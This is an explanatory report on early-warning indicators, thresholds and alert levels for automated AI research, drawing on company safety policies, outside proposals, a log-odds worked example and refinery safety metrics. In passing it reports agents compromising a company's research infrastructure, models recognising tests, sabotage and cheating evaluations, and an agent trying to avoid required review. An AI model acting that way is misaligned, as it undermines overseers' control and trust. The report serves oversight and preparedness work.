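# Early warning indicators for automated AI research: what to measure, where to set alerts and how to respond

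## What automated AI research is and why warning must come early

Automated AI research is the use of AI to do parts of AI development, from choosing ideas to analysing results. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now rely on it every day. Several AI companies have also named a degree of automation at which they would want stronger safeguards than they have now. Those safeguards take time to build, so a company that wants them ready in time has to know well in advance that it is approaching that point. An early warning system is a set of measurements for this purpose, each with a level at which someone must act.

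### The stages of AI research

A researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. The researcher has to decide whether the idea deserves scarce computing time, design a test, write the code, assemble the data, and start a training run and keep it from crashing. The researcher then has to check whether any improvement is real or due to chance, and report the result to colleagues, who may put the change into the company's next large model.

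OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, divides the work in much the same way. It uses a six-phase scheme from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. A failure in any phase can hold up the rest.

AI contributes most in the middle phases of research. It does this work through agents, which are programs built on a language model that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor. In January 2026, agents produced mostly code for OpenAI's researchers. By August they were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

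In October, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This is an unaided share, the fraction of research work, measured in a stated unit, that AI completes without human intervention. It covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and their choices changed during the year, so better delegation may explain part of the rise. Success also varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of a finished model).

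People still mostly choose the research ideas, though perhaps not for long. OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra for its November study, and its researchers credited those ideas to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. The same researchers complained about the agents' judgment, The Rundown AI noted, and one had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

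### Recursive self-improvement and the harms people fear from it

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. In a weak form the loop already exists. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a 2025 expert workshop confirmed that leading companies use their best models, often before public release, to build better ones. In the full form, AI systems would run the entire process with little or no human involvement.

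OpenAI wants to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Besides commercial reasons, it argues that such a system could work on safety and on defences against dangerous AI. The company admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that many safety experts doubt safety research would speed up as much as everything else.

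One feared harm is that progress will outpace safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up"; Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. Faster progress also leaves less time to respond to a warning. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company needs six months to put new safeguards in place, and that it sets an alert at a point twelve months short of the danger at last year's pace. It has six months to spare. If automation then triples the pace of research, the same distance takes four months, and the safeguards arrive two months late. An alert level that was early enough for human-paced research may therefore be too late for automated research, and the delay grows as automation speeds up research further.

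The other feared harm is research that people no longer understand well enough to oversee. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects remarks from inside the companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people there are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models, and admitted to barely looking at raw code. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, not a survey, but the speakers have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Bodkin and colleagues add that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before any of it becomes too difficult for an expert to follow.

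Companies can partly make up for this by having software watch the agents. One important method is to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to Kahn, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing".

The second harm gives another reason for early warning, besides the time it takes to build safeguards. The researchers who would have to interpret an alert and decide what to do are the same ones who are losing their grasp of the work, so a warning is more useful if it comes while they still understand their own systems.

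### Explosion or ordinary tools

People disagree about whether the loop will run away. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held the workshop mentioned above in July 2025 to explore this disagreement among people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Some participants saw the automation of AI research as the first stage of a feedback loop, while others thought it was closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

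Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which things might go:

- In the "explosion" version, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and a boost of perhaps 20% over human researchers becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. Each bottleneck gives way because progress on it has also become faster.
- In the "fizzle" version, automation goes just as far, but each further improvement costs more effort than the last one saved, and capabilities level off.
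- In the version based on Amdahl's law, some activities resist automation and set the pace for all the others.
- In the "expanding pie" version, researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of human contribution. It may be very fast, but people stay central to it.

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer science, and it is useful for seeing what the two sides disagree about. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

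1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast (again, invented values), the whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not push that figure past 5, because people would still be doing the remaining 20% at the old speed. The ceiling is 10 at 90%, 50 at 98% and 100 at 99%. People who expect an explosion think p will keep climbing towards 1, while those who see AI as an ordinary tool think it will level off below 1, or that new human work will keep appearing, which the formula ignores. Because the ceiling rises most steeply as p nears 1, a company could automate most of its research with modest effects on its pace, and then see large effects from automating the last few per cent.

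The workshop concluded that evidence may not settle the matter in advance, so extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand. Toner and colleagues found that each side can explain away evidence that doesn't fit its view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could see a lack of general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software and predict a rapid catch-up. When AI takes over more tasks, those expecting fast progress see momentum, while sceptics reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

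The workshop is old by the standards of this field, and its findings are participants' judgments rather than experimental results. But the newer figures leave the same two possibilities open. A 75% failure rate on complex inference code might reflect a lasting barrier, or it might fall next year.

A company can start measuring before this dispute is resolved, by choosing a degree of automation that would call for stronger safeguards and watching for it. Most participants still agreed that explosion scenarios are possible and justify preparing now, and that better indicators would be worth having.

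### The basic terms

The vocabulary of early warning is mostly borrowed from industries that have long used alarms. All figures in the examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The level of capability or automation at which a company has said that it must have stronger safeguards or halt | AI completes 90% of month-long research projects unaided |
| Alert level | The reading, set short of the threshold, at which someone must act | The same measurement reaches 50% |
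| Lead time | The time between an alert and the crossing of the threshold | The reading is 50% in March and 90% in November: eight months |
| Leading indicator | A measurement that changes before the event of concern | Scores on a test of experiment design rise before researchers hand that work to AI |
| Lagging indicator | A measurement that changes only once the event has begun or its effects have appeared | The company stops hiring research engineers after agents have taken over their tasks |
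| False alarm | An alert raised when the threshold is not in fact approaching | The reading passes 50% because researchers have begun to delegate easier projects |
| Missed onset | An approach to the threshold that raises no alert, or raises it too late for the response | A new model takes the reading from 40% to 92% between two quarterly measurements |

People often confuse the threshold with the alert level, but a company that waits until it reaches its threshold to begin preparing has no lead time. Lowering the alert level without changing the measurement reduces missed onsets but increases false alarms.

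Researchers can disagree about whether an indicator leads or lags. Toner and colleagues count tests of research skill as potential leading indicators, because AI must be able to do a task before anyone adopts it for that task, and they count information about use inside companies as trailing. Bodkin and colleagues, discussing another group's proposals, put AI's performance on research tests among the lagging measures. The answer depends partly on which event the indicator is meant to warn of. A test score may rise well before AI takes over a company's research but too late to warn that people have stopped reading the code.

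### Published figures without trigger values

Outsiders can now see more of this than they could at the time of the workshop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. OpenAI has published comparable figures on agent use, experiments and task success. But when Bodkin and colleagues reviewed these metrics in October 2026, they found that neither company had proposed values at which the metrics would trigger limits. They also acknowledged the difficulty behind this: nobody has an agreed way to tell which reading means too much risk. (Their own suggestion is to test whether researchers can explain their work, and to stop the work if they cannot.)

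OpenAI has instead made a general promise to slow or stop when it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. After discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. That pause followed an incident, but in August OpenAI responded to something more like an alert. Early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety framework, so the company confined work on the model to more secure environments. This shows that a company can tie a response to a measurement while the evidence is still preliminary, but OpenAI had not done so for its automation figures.

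The gap seems to have remained open into early December, although both companies have moved towards some kind of limit. In November, Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The proposal is structured as a trigger, but its main measurement would be pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a measure of how well a model compresses text before its later training. Because loss measures the model, a company could automate much more of its research without any change in loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

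For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future AI more capable, according to the announcement quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). A wait of any length applies to every frontier model alike, whether the unaided share is 20% or 90%, so it limits the pace of research but gives no warning. To turn the published figures into alarms, a company would first have to say which event they are supposed to precede and how many months it would need to prepare.

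## Defining the threshold and the time needed to respond

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each described a level of AI research automation they would consider dangerous. The descriptions differ in how much faster research must become, and in whether anyone could tell at a given time that the company had reached that level.

### The companies' written thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level when it can recursively improve itself,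 and OpenAI would accept either of two signs of this. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for instance), and that OpenAI sustains this pace for several months. At Critical, the company is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the April 2025 framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

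Only the lagging indicator has numbers attached, and it would be confirmed late. At four weeks a generation, OpenAI would build about three new generations of model in the three months or so needed to confirm that the pace was lasting. The leading indicator should come sooner, but the framework includes no test for it. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that if this indicator means more than the narrow superhuman skills models already have, OpenAI should state the criterion. It also notes that the system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document released with the model) named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. Without them, OpenAI alone would judge whether it had met a standard it has not defined.

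The framework does provide for some warning. OpenAI says it set the earlier High threshold because, by that point, it must have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. It also uses "indicative thresholds", test scores chosen in advance that suggest a model may have reached a given level. And it promises to start work on safeguards once a system appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. But the framework gives no indicative score for self-improvement, and it does not relate the distance between High and Critical to the number of months the safeguards would take. The warning was short in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had reached the conclusion that it could not rule out critical capabilities "last night" when it announced it.

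The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets one threshold for automated research, which the company can meet in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. The earlier rate must be the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and the new rate must also be double what the company would otherwise expect.

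Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold, because two years at the normal pace give 9 × 9. This is a much stronger condition than researchers getting twice as much done, and Anthropic (2026) reworded the policy in April because people could read the earlier version either way.

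The words "or expects" in Anthropic's threshold allow for early warning, since the company can declare it crossed before any model has shown the speed-up. They also make the crossing hard for anyone else to observe. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had access to the private version. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

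In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had passed the company's threshold. On 9 November Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it told investors that it had determined the threshold to be met, based on the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research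 is heading.

Informed people disagreed for months about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, even though it included an exact number. When the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, a threshold of 2 cannot work as a tripwire. Outsiders are in an even worse position to judge, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations even for those who saw it.

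Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. It used to have one, a separate, lower level that applied from March 2025 to AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached this level, and said that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like. On most of the relevant tests, its models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic's judgment in its February 2026 risk report rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

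The consequences of crossing the threshold have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current policy lists what the company plans to do at the threshold, including far stronger security and comprehensive logs of its AI development. It also recommends measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to take alone.

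Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats the danger as one of misuse. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the framework's 2025 description of the risk as "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", which could lead to the unsafe spread of other powerful models. That wording describes a harm but gives no rate of progress to compare with a measurement, and waiting to observe the harm would leave no warning. Since its first edition in 2024, however, the framework has relied on early warning evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is approaching a dangerous level before it gets there.

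### Two proposals from outside the companies

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), a note published by the research organisation Forethought, starts from the need for warning and develops a threshold and its warning signs together. The threshold is AI that could make software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Software progress means everything that improves AI without more computing power. A company can track most of it by measuring how quickly the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls. If that amount used to halve every twelve months, the threshold is a halving every four months, or an eightfold fall in a year. Davidson estimates that this would take AI able to automate more than 75% of research tasks. That is consistent with Amdahl's law, under which automating two-thirds of the work could at most triple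 the pace, even if the AI were infinitely fast.

Davidson's first warning sign is that progress has already doubled, plausibly because of AI. To be sure that the doubling isn't a fluke, the company measures every two months and looks for three years' worth of progress within 18 months. This long window delays the warning. Suppose, hypothetically, that the pace rises steadily from normal to triple over 18 months. The average pace is exactly double, so the company records three years of progress on the day it reaches the threshold, which leaves no lead time. Davidson also offers a shorter window for cases where AI is very likely the cause, which looks for one year's worth of progress in six months. In the same example, the shorter window would trigger the warning after twelve months, six months before the threshold.

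The second sign is meant for sudden acceleration, which any measure of past progress would catch too late. The company tests whether a model can do many research tasks, for example ten, on its own, and argues that a model unable to do five could not speed up research much. The test only has to be easy enough that no model capable of tripling the pace of progress could plausibly fail it. Failure is therefore reassuring, but a pass is only weak evidence that a model could speed up research that much. Davidson proposes that the company pause at either sign unless it has strong protections in place, but calls the proposal a rough research note and is not very confident in its numbers.

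Clymer and colleagues set out two thresholds that came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. A company crosses the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Companies won't test this directly, but they can ask staff to imagine it, and OpenAI has asked a similar question. The median researcher there said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*. That is close to half, but answers to a hypothetical question about one's own team are weak evidence about a whole company.

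The second threshold is AI that could improve itself, or other systems, to the point of causing catastrophe within about a year. It would need less than 100 times the computing used to train frontier models, and help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By catastrophe the paper means tens of millions of deaths or the disruption of key government institutions. No one could safely observe that directly, and Clymer and colleagues think it may never happen. They describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", meaning goals for what companies should have ready and by when. They suggest watching for the approach of the first threshold by tracking how much code agents write by themselves, how long a task agents can do, and how helpful technical staff find them.

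Several of these proposals involve a multiple of some earlier pace, but the multiples measure different things, so they can't be compared on a single scale.

| Proposal | Multiple | What has to speed up | Compared with | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | 5 | Time to produce a new generation of model | 2024 | Sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | 2 | AI capabilities overall, from all causes | Fastest extended rate without much AI help, and the rate otherwise expected | Observed or expected |
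| Davidson, threshold | 3 | Software progress only | 2020–23 | AI that could cause it |
| Davidson, first warning sign | 2 | Software progress only | 2020–23 | Three years' progress in 18 months |

A company could double its software progress without its computing supply growing any faster, which would trigger Davidson's warning but not meet Anthropic's condition.

### Whether a concrete line drifts away from the risk

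All of these lines trade precision against relevance. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports this as one of the main objections to red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. The participants were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them. A forecasting researcher described the main problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model can pass the benchmark without being able to speed up research, or it can speed up research in a way the benchmark doesn't test. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes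 the danger directly, but nobody can say what measurement would show it.

Anthropic's experience bears this out. The company had concrete tests, its models saturated them, and it had to fall back on asking its staff.

Other participants worried about timing. One said a threshold set too early could hold back beneficial work, while one set too late would be useless when needed. A researcher at a frontier company expected that AI might reach the chosen threshold and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, to fixed thresholds. The sample was small and not random (the study invited 182 people), so the split is weak evidence of the field's views as a whole. But the argument about concreteness doesn't depend on how many people hold it.

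One option is to use several imperfect signs and act when any of them appears. OpenAI, Anthropic and Davidson each do this on a small scale by accepting either of two signs. How much this helps depends on whether the signs fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two signs would miss 30% of real approaches to the threshold (an invented figure). Both would miss only 9% if their misses were independent, but 30% if the same blind spot caused them, in which case the second sign would add nothing.

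Davidson's pair does well by this standard. The measured pace fails when acceleration is sudden, but the task test can give warning before anyone has put the model to work. The task test might fail because its ten tasks are unlike real research, but the measured pace would still show a gradual speed-up. OpenAI's two indicators for Critical combine less well, because one lacks a criterion and the other comes late. Anthropic's two conditions may amount to a single threshold in practice, because a company whose models could replace its entire research staff would probably have seen or expected a doubling already. Among the indicators in Clymer and colleagues' paper, the volume of AI-written code and the opinions of staff could both rise simply because agents had become fashionable, so the length of tasks agents can do is the more independent check.

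The reply therefore works only if the lines are chosen to have different weaknesses, and every added line is another source of false alarms. It also doesn't address the objection that people may be wrong about which level of automation is dangerous. That error matters less for an alert than for a red line in the interviewees' sense, because a misplaced red line could halt a company for no reason, while a misplaced alert level might lead to some weeks of unnecessary preparation.

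### Working backwards from the threshold

Once a company has chosen a threshold, however imperfect, it can work out how much warning it needs before the threshold is crossed. This lead time has to cover the period from when the indicator reaches the alert level until the safeguards work. Detecting the change takes as long as the gap between measurements plus the time to process them. The company then has to confirm that the reading is real, decide what to do, and install the safeguards. It also needs a margin for whatever goes wrong. A hypothetical company might allow one month for detection, one for confirmation, two weeks for the decision, three months for the safeguards and two weeks of margin, for a total of six months.

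For detection, Davidson asks for a measurement every two months. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. A change just after that date could therefore take up to seven months to appear in the next regular report. However, Anthropic's policy also requires a separate analysis within 30 days if the company determines that an internal model poses much greater risks.

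Confirmation can take even longer than detection. On 5 November, METR published its view that the models of 15 July might have crossed Anthropic's threshold, and Anthropic made its own determination five days later. Reaching an agreed assessment therefore took nearly four months, though this was not necessarily a four-month delay, because METR never established that the July models had crossed the threshold. Still, the case suggests that a month for confirmation is optimistic when the evidence is ambiguous and an outside party has to review it.

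Companies can make decisions quickly, as OpenAI's overnight conclusion about cyber capabilities suggests, but installing safeguards is likely to be the longest step. Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that most of the safety practices they recommend need more than two years of preparation, and that security against the best-resourced attackers would take years of concerted effort. A company that has made good use of the time since then has less left to do.

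An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that tests would give warning well before models reached a dangerous scale. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. A margin measured in months has the same problem, because turning a test score into a date requires knowing how fast the score will rise.

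### A worked example

For example, OpenAI's unaided share for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, an average of 3.3 percentage points a month. A projection from these figures should follow a curve, because success rates usually climb slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the top, and a straight line would eventually pass 100%.

Log-odds deal with both problems. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

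log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

At a 23% success rate, the odds are 0.23/0.77, or about 0.30, and the log-odds are −1.21. At 46%, the odds are about 0.85 and the log-odds are −0.16. The log-odds therefore rose by 1.05 over seven months, or 0.15 a month, so the odds of success grew by about 16% a month. If the log-odds rise steadily, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve that never reaches 100%.

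Now suppose that the threshold is an unaided share of 80%. This figure is purely illustrative, and neither OpenAI nor anyone else has said that 80% on these tasks would be dangerous. Its log-odds are 1.39. The alert level follows from

log-odds of alert level = log-odds of threshold − (monthly rise × lead time in months).

With a response time of six months, the alert threshold is 1.39 − 0.15 × 6 = 0.49, which converts back to about 62%. A company that acted when the reading reached 62% would have its safeguards ready just as the reading reached 80%.

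If growth doubled to 0.30 a month, the alert level would fall to about 40%, which October's reading of 46% already exceeds. Going from 46% to 80% at that rate would take a little over five months, less time than the response would take. The table shows this case and others, all with the same invented threshold of 80%.

| Case | Monthly rise in log-odds | Response time | Alert level | October reading |
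|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks | 0.150 | 6 months | 62% | 46% |
| The same, growth doubled | 0.300 | 6 months | 40% | 46%, too late |
| The same, slower response | 0.150 | 12 months | 40% | 46%, too late |
| The same, two-year response | 0.150 | 24 months | 10% | 46%, too late |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks | 0.183 | 6 months | 57% | 35% |

The formula multiplies the response time by the growth rate, so doubling either one lowers the alert level by the same amount. The company cannot easily control how fast its agents improve, but it can shorten its response by preparing safeguards before any alert. If the response took the two years that Clymer and colleagues had in mind, the alert level would be about 10%. That is below even the March reading, so work on a safeguard that takes this long has to be under way already.

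The last row uses the other pair of figures from EconoTimes, a rise from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This rise is faster, so the alert level is lower, even though the company and the months are the same.

These calculations do not forecast when OpenAI's agents will reach 80%. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so two points cannot show whether growth is steady, speeding up or levelling off. Errors of five percentage points in opposite directions would also move the six-month alert level up or down by about ten points. The level would be 71% if the March figure were really 28% and the October one 41%, and 51% if they were 18% and 51%.

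OpenAI also used a revised method for the comparison, and another revision could change the slope even if the agents stayed the same. Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could bias the slope in either direction. True growth is slower than 0.15 if researchers learned over the summer to delegate the tasks that agents do well. If they instead began delegating harder work, true growth is faster and the alert should be set below 62%.

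## Choosing indicators that move before the event

A company that needs six months to respond needs measurements that change at least six months before the threshold is crossed. Oil refineries and chemical plants have long had a similar problem. Their worst accidents are too rare for a plant to learn from its own record, so managers have to track something that changes earlier, and they have sometimes chosen the wrong measure.

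### Injury rates at the Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tower without draining any, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded in 2007 that BP had relied on its personal injury rate, which was a misleading measure of safety. The rate was very low, and in July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting executive that it was their "best ever". But most injuries at work come from falls and other simple mishaps, which have little to do with whether a tower is about to overflow, so the rate can improve while the equipment gets worse.

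BP also had figures that suggested the risk was rising. Accidental releases of material at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the completion rate for action items on process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases) fell from 95% to 79%. The manager responsible said the rate had fallen since BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses. Eight days before the explosion, a business plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". According to the CSB, BP executives had considered stepping in further but held back because the injury rate had improved.

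BP had early indicators, and some of them had been getting worse for two years. But it had no rule requiring anyone to act on them, and it relied on a more comforting number instead. An AI company could make a similar mistake by relying on, for example, a falling rate of harmful answers to customers. That decline is worth having, but it shows little about whether people or AI systems are doing the company's research.

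### A pair of indicators for each safeguard

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had already been working with the chemical industry on better indicators after accidents at another BP site, in Grangemouth, Scotland. HSE published the result in 2006 as *Developing process safety indicators*, often known by its series code, HSG254. Its main idea, "dual assurance", is to give each important safeguard at least one leading and one lagging indicator.

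A company using the method first identifies what could go wrong and lists the safeguards against it. For each safeguard, the company defines success and picks a lagging indicator that shows whether the safeguard has succeeded. It then works out which parts of the safeguard have to work every time and picks leading indicators to check them. For a maintenance programme, success might mean that no critical equipment fails through wear. The lagging indicator would be the number of such failures, and a leading indicator would be the percentage of critical equipment that staff inspected on schedule.

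The company also sets a tolerance, or alert level, for each leading indicator, and senior managers must be told when a deviation reaches it. HSE says the management team should set the tolerance, rather than the person who runs the activity, and that someone should follow up every breach. It also recommends having only a few indicators, because busy managers soon lose interest in a long list.

The two readings are most useful when they disagree. If the leading indicators look good but failures keep happening, the safeguard probably doesn't work. If the leading indicators look bad but nothing has failed, HSE suggests that the company is probably measuring something too far removed from the safeguard. This second rule is risky for rare events, because a company that has only been lucky so far could follow it and drop a good indicator shortly before an accident.

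HSE's leading indicators all check safeguards, because in a refinery the hazard stays much the same while the safeguards wear out. At an AI company, the hazard itself grows as agents become more capable, even if every safeguard works as well as before. The company therefore needs indicators of how much research AI can do and is doing, in addition to indicators of how well people oversee it.

### Four tiers, from accidents to safeguards

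After Texas City, the CSB asked the steelworkers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to develop a standard set of indicators. API first published the standard in 2010, and the current edition is *Recommended Practice 754* (2021). It has four tiers, which API (2012) described as a continuum from most lagging to most leading. The standard does not cover AI companies, so the last column below gives invented counterparts for one.

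| Tier | At a refinery | Possible counterpart at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release of material with serious consequences | An agent corrupts the training of a model that the company then releases |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences | An agent's faulty code ruins a week of experiments |
| 3 | A challenge to a safety system that stops short of a serious release, such as pressure above the safe limit | A monitor blocks an agent that tries to avoid a required review |
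| 4 | The condition of safeguards, such as overdue inspections or unfinished training | Reviews of what agents are allowed to do are overdue |

Tiers 1 and 2 have exact definitions, so companies can publish their event rates and compare them. The rate is the number of events per 200,000 hours of work, about what 100 people work in a year. Plants differ too much for uniform definitions in Tiers 3 and 4, so each company picks its own indicators there and uses them internally. As a result, the indicators that should give the most warning are also the hardest for outsiders to see or compare. The same problem would arise with AI companies, because each one organises its research differently.

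An indicator in Tier 4 may still give no warning. *Process Safety Metrics*, a set of training slides from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, teaches companies to test their Tier 3 and 4 indicators for "leading value". A refinery could do this by checking whether past changes in an indicator came before chemical releases. An AI company has no past crossings of the threshold to check against, but it can look back at smaller events. For each time agents took over another kind of work, such as monitoring training runs, it can check which measurements changed beforehand.

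The standard's history also raises a concern about who writes the indicators. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) accepted API's work as an adequate response, but noted that the drafting committee had not included the regulators, environmental groups and community leaders the board had hoped for.

### Fourteen metrics for AI research

For AI research, the closest thing to such a catalogue is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). It proposes 14 metrics for how far companies have automated their research, how fast AI is progressing and how well people oversee the process. It focuses especially on the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. The metrics fall into four groups.

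The five experimental metrics come from tests on AI systems. They include scores on research tasks and results from tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or cheating on a task. They can change before a company gives an AI system any real work, so they offer the earliest warning. Their costs vary widely. Many companies already run both kinds of test, but comparing AI working alone with people and with mixed teams means recruiting skilled researchers. Another metric is the percentage of sabotage attempts that a company's oversight catches when testers tell an AI system to attempt sabotage. Measuring this requires a realistic, isolated copy of the company's research environment.

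Test results can mislead because real research is longer and messier than a test, and because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The fifth experimental metric, computing efficiency, is close to Davidson's measure of software progress. It changes later than the others and doesn't show whether AI caused the gains.

There are two survey metrics. The first is what staff say about how they use AI and how much faster it makes them, which is easy to collect but subjective. The second is the part AI plays in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or deploying a model. The people making the decision would report whether AI had drafted the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. A company could add these questions to the form managers use to approve a training run,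 so that they answer when they make the decision. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. The metric also doesn't show whether the decisions were good.

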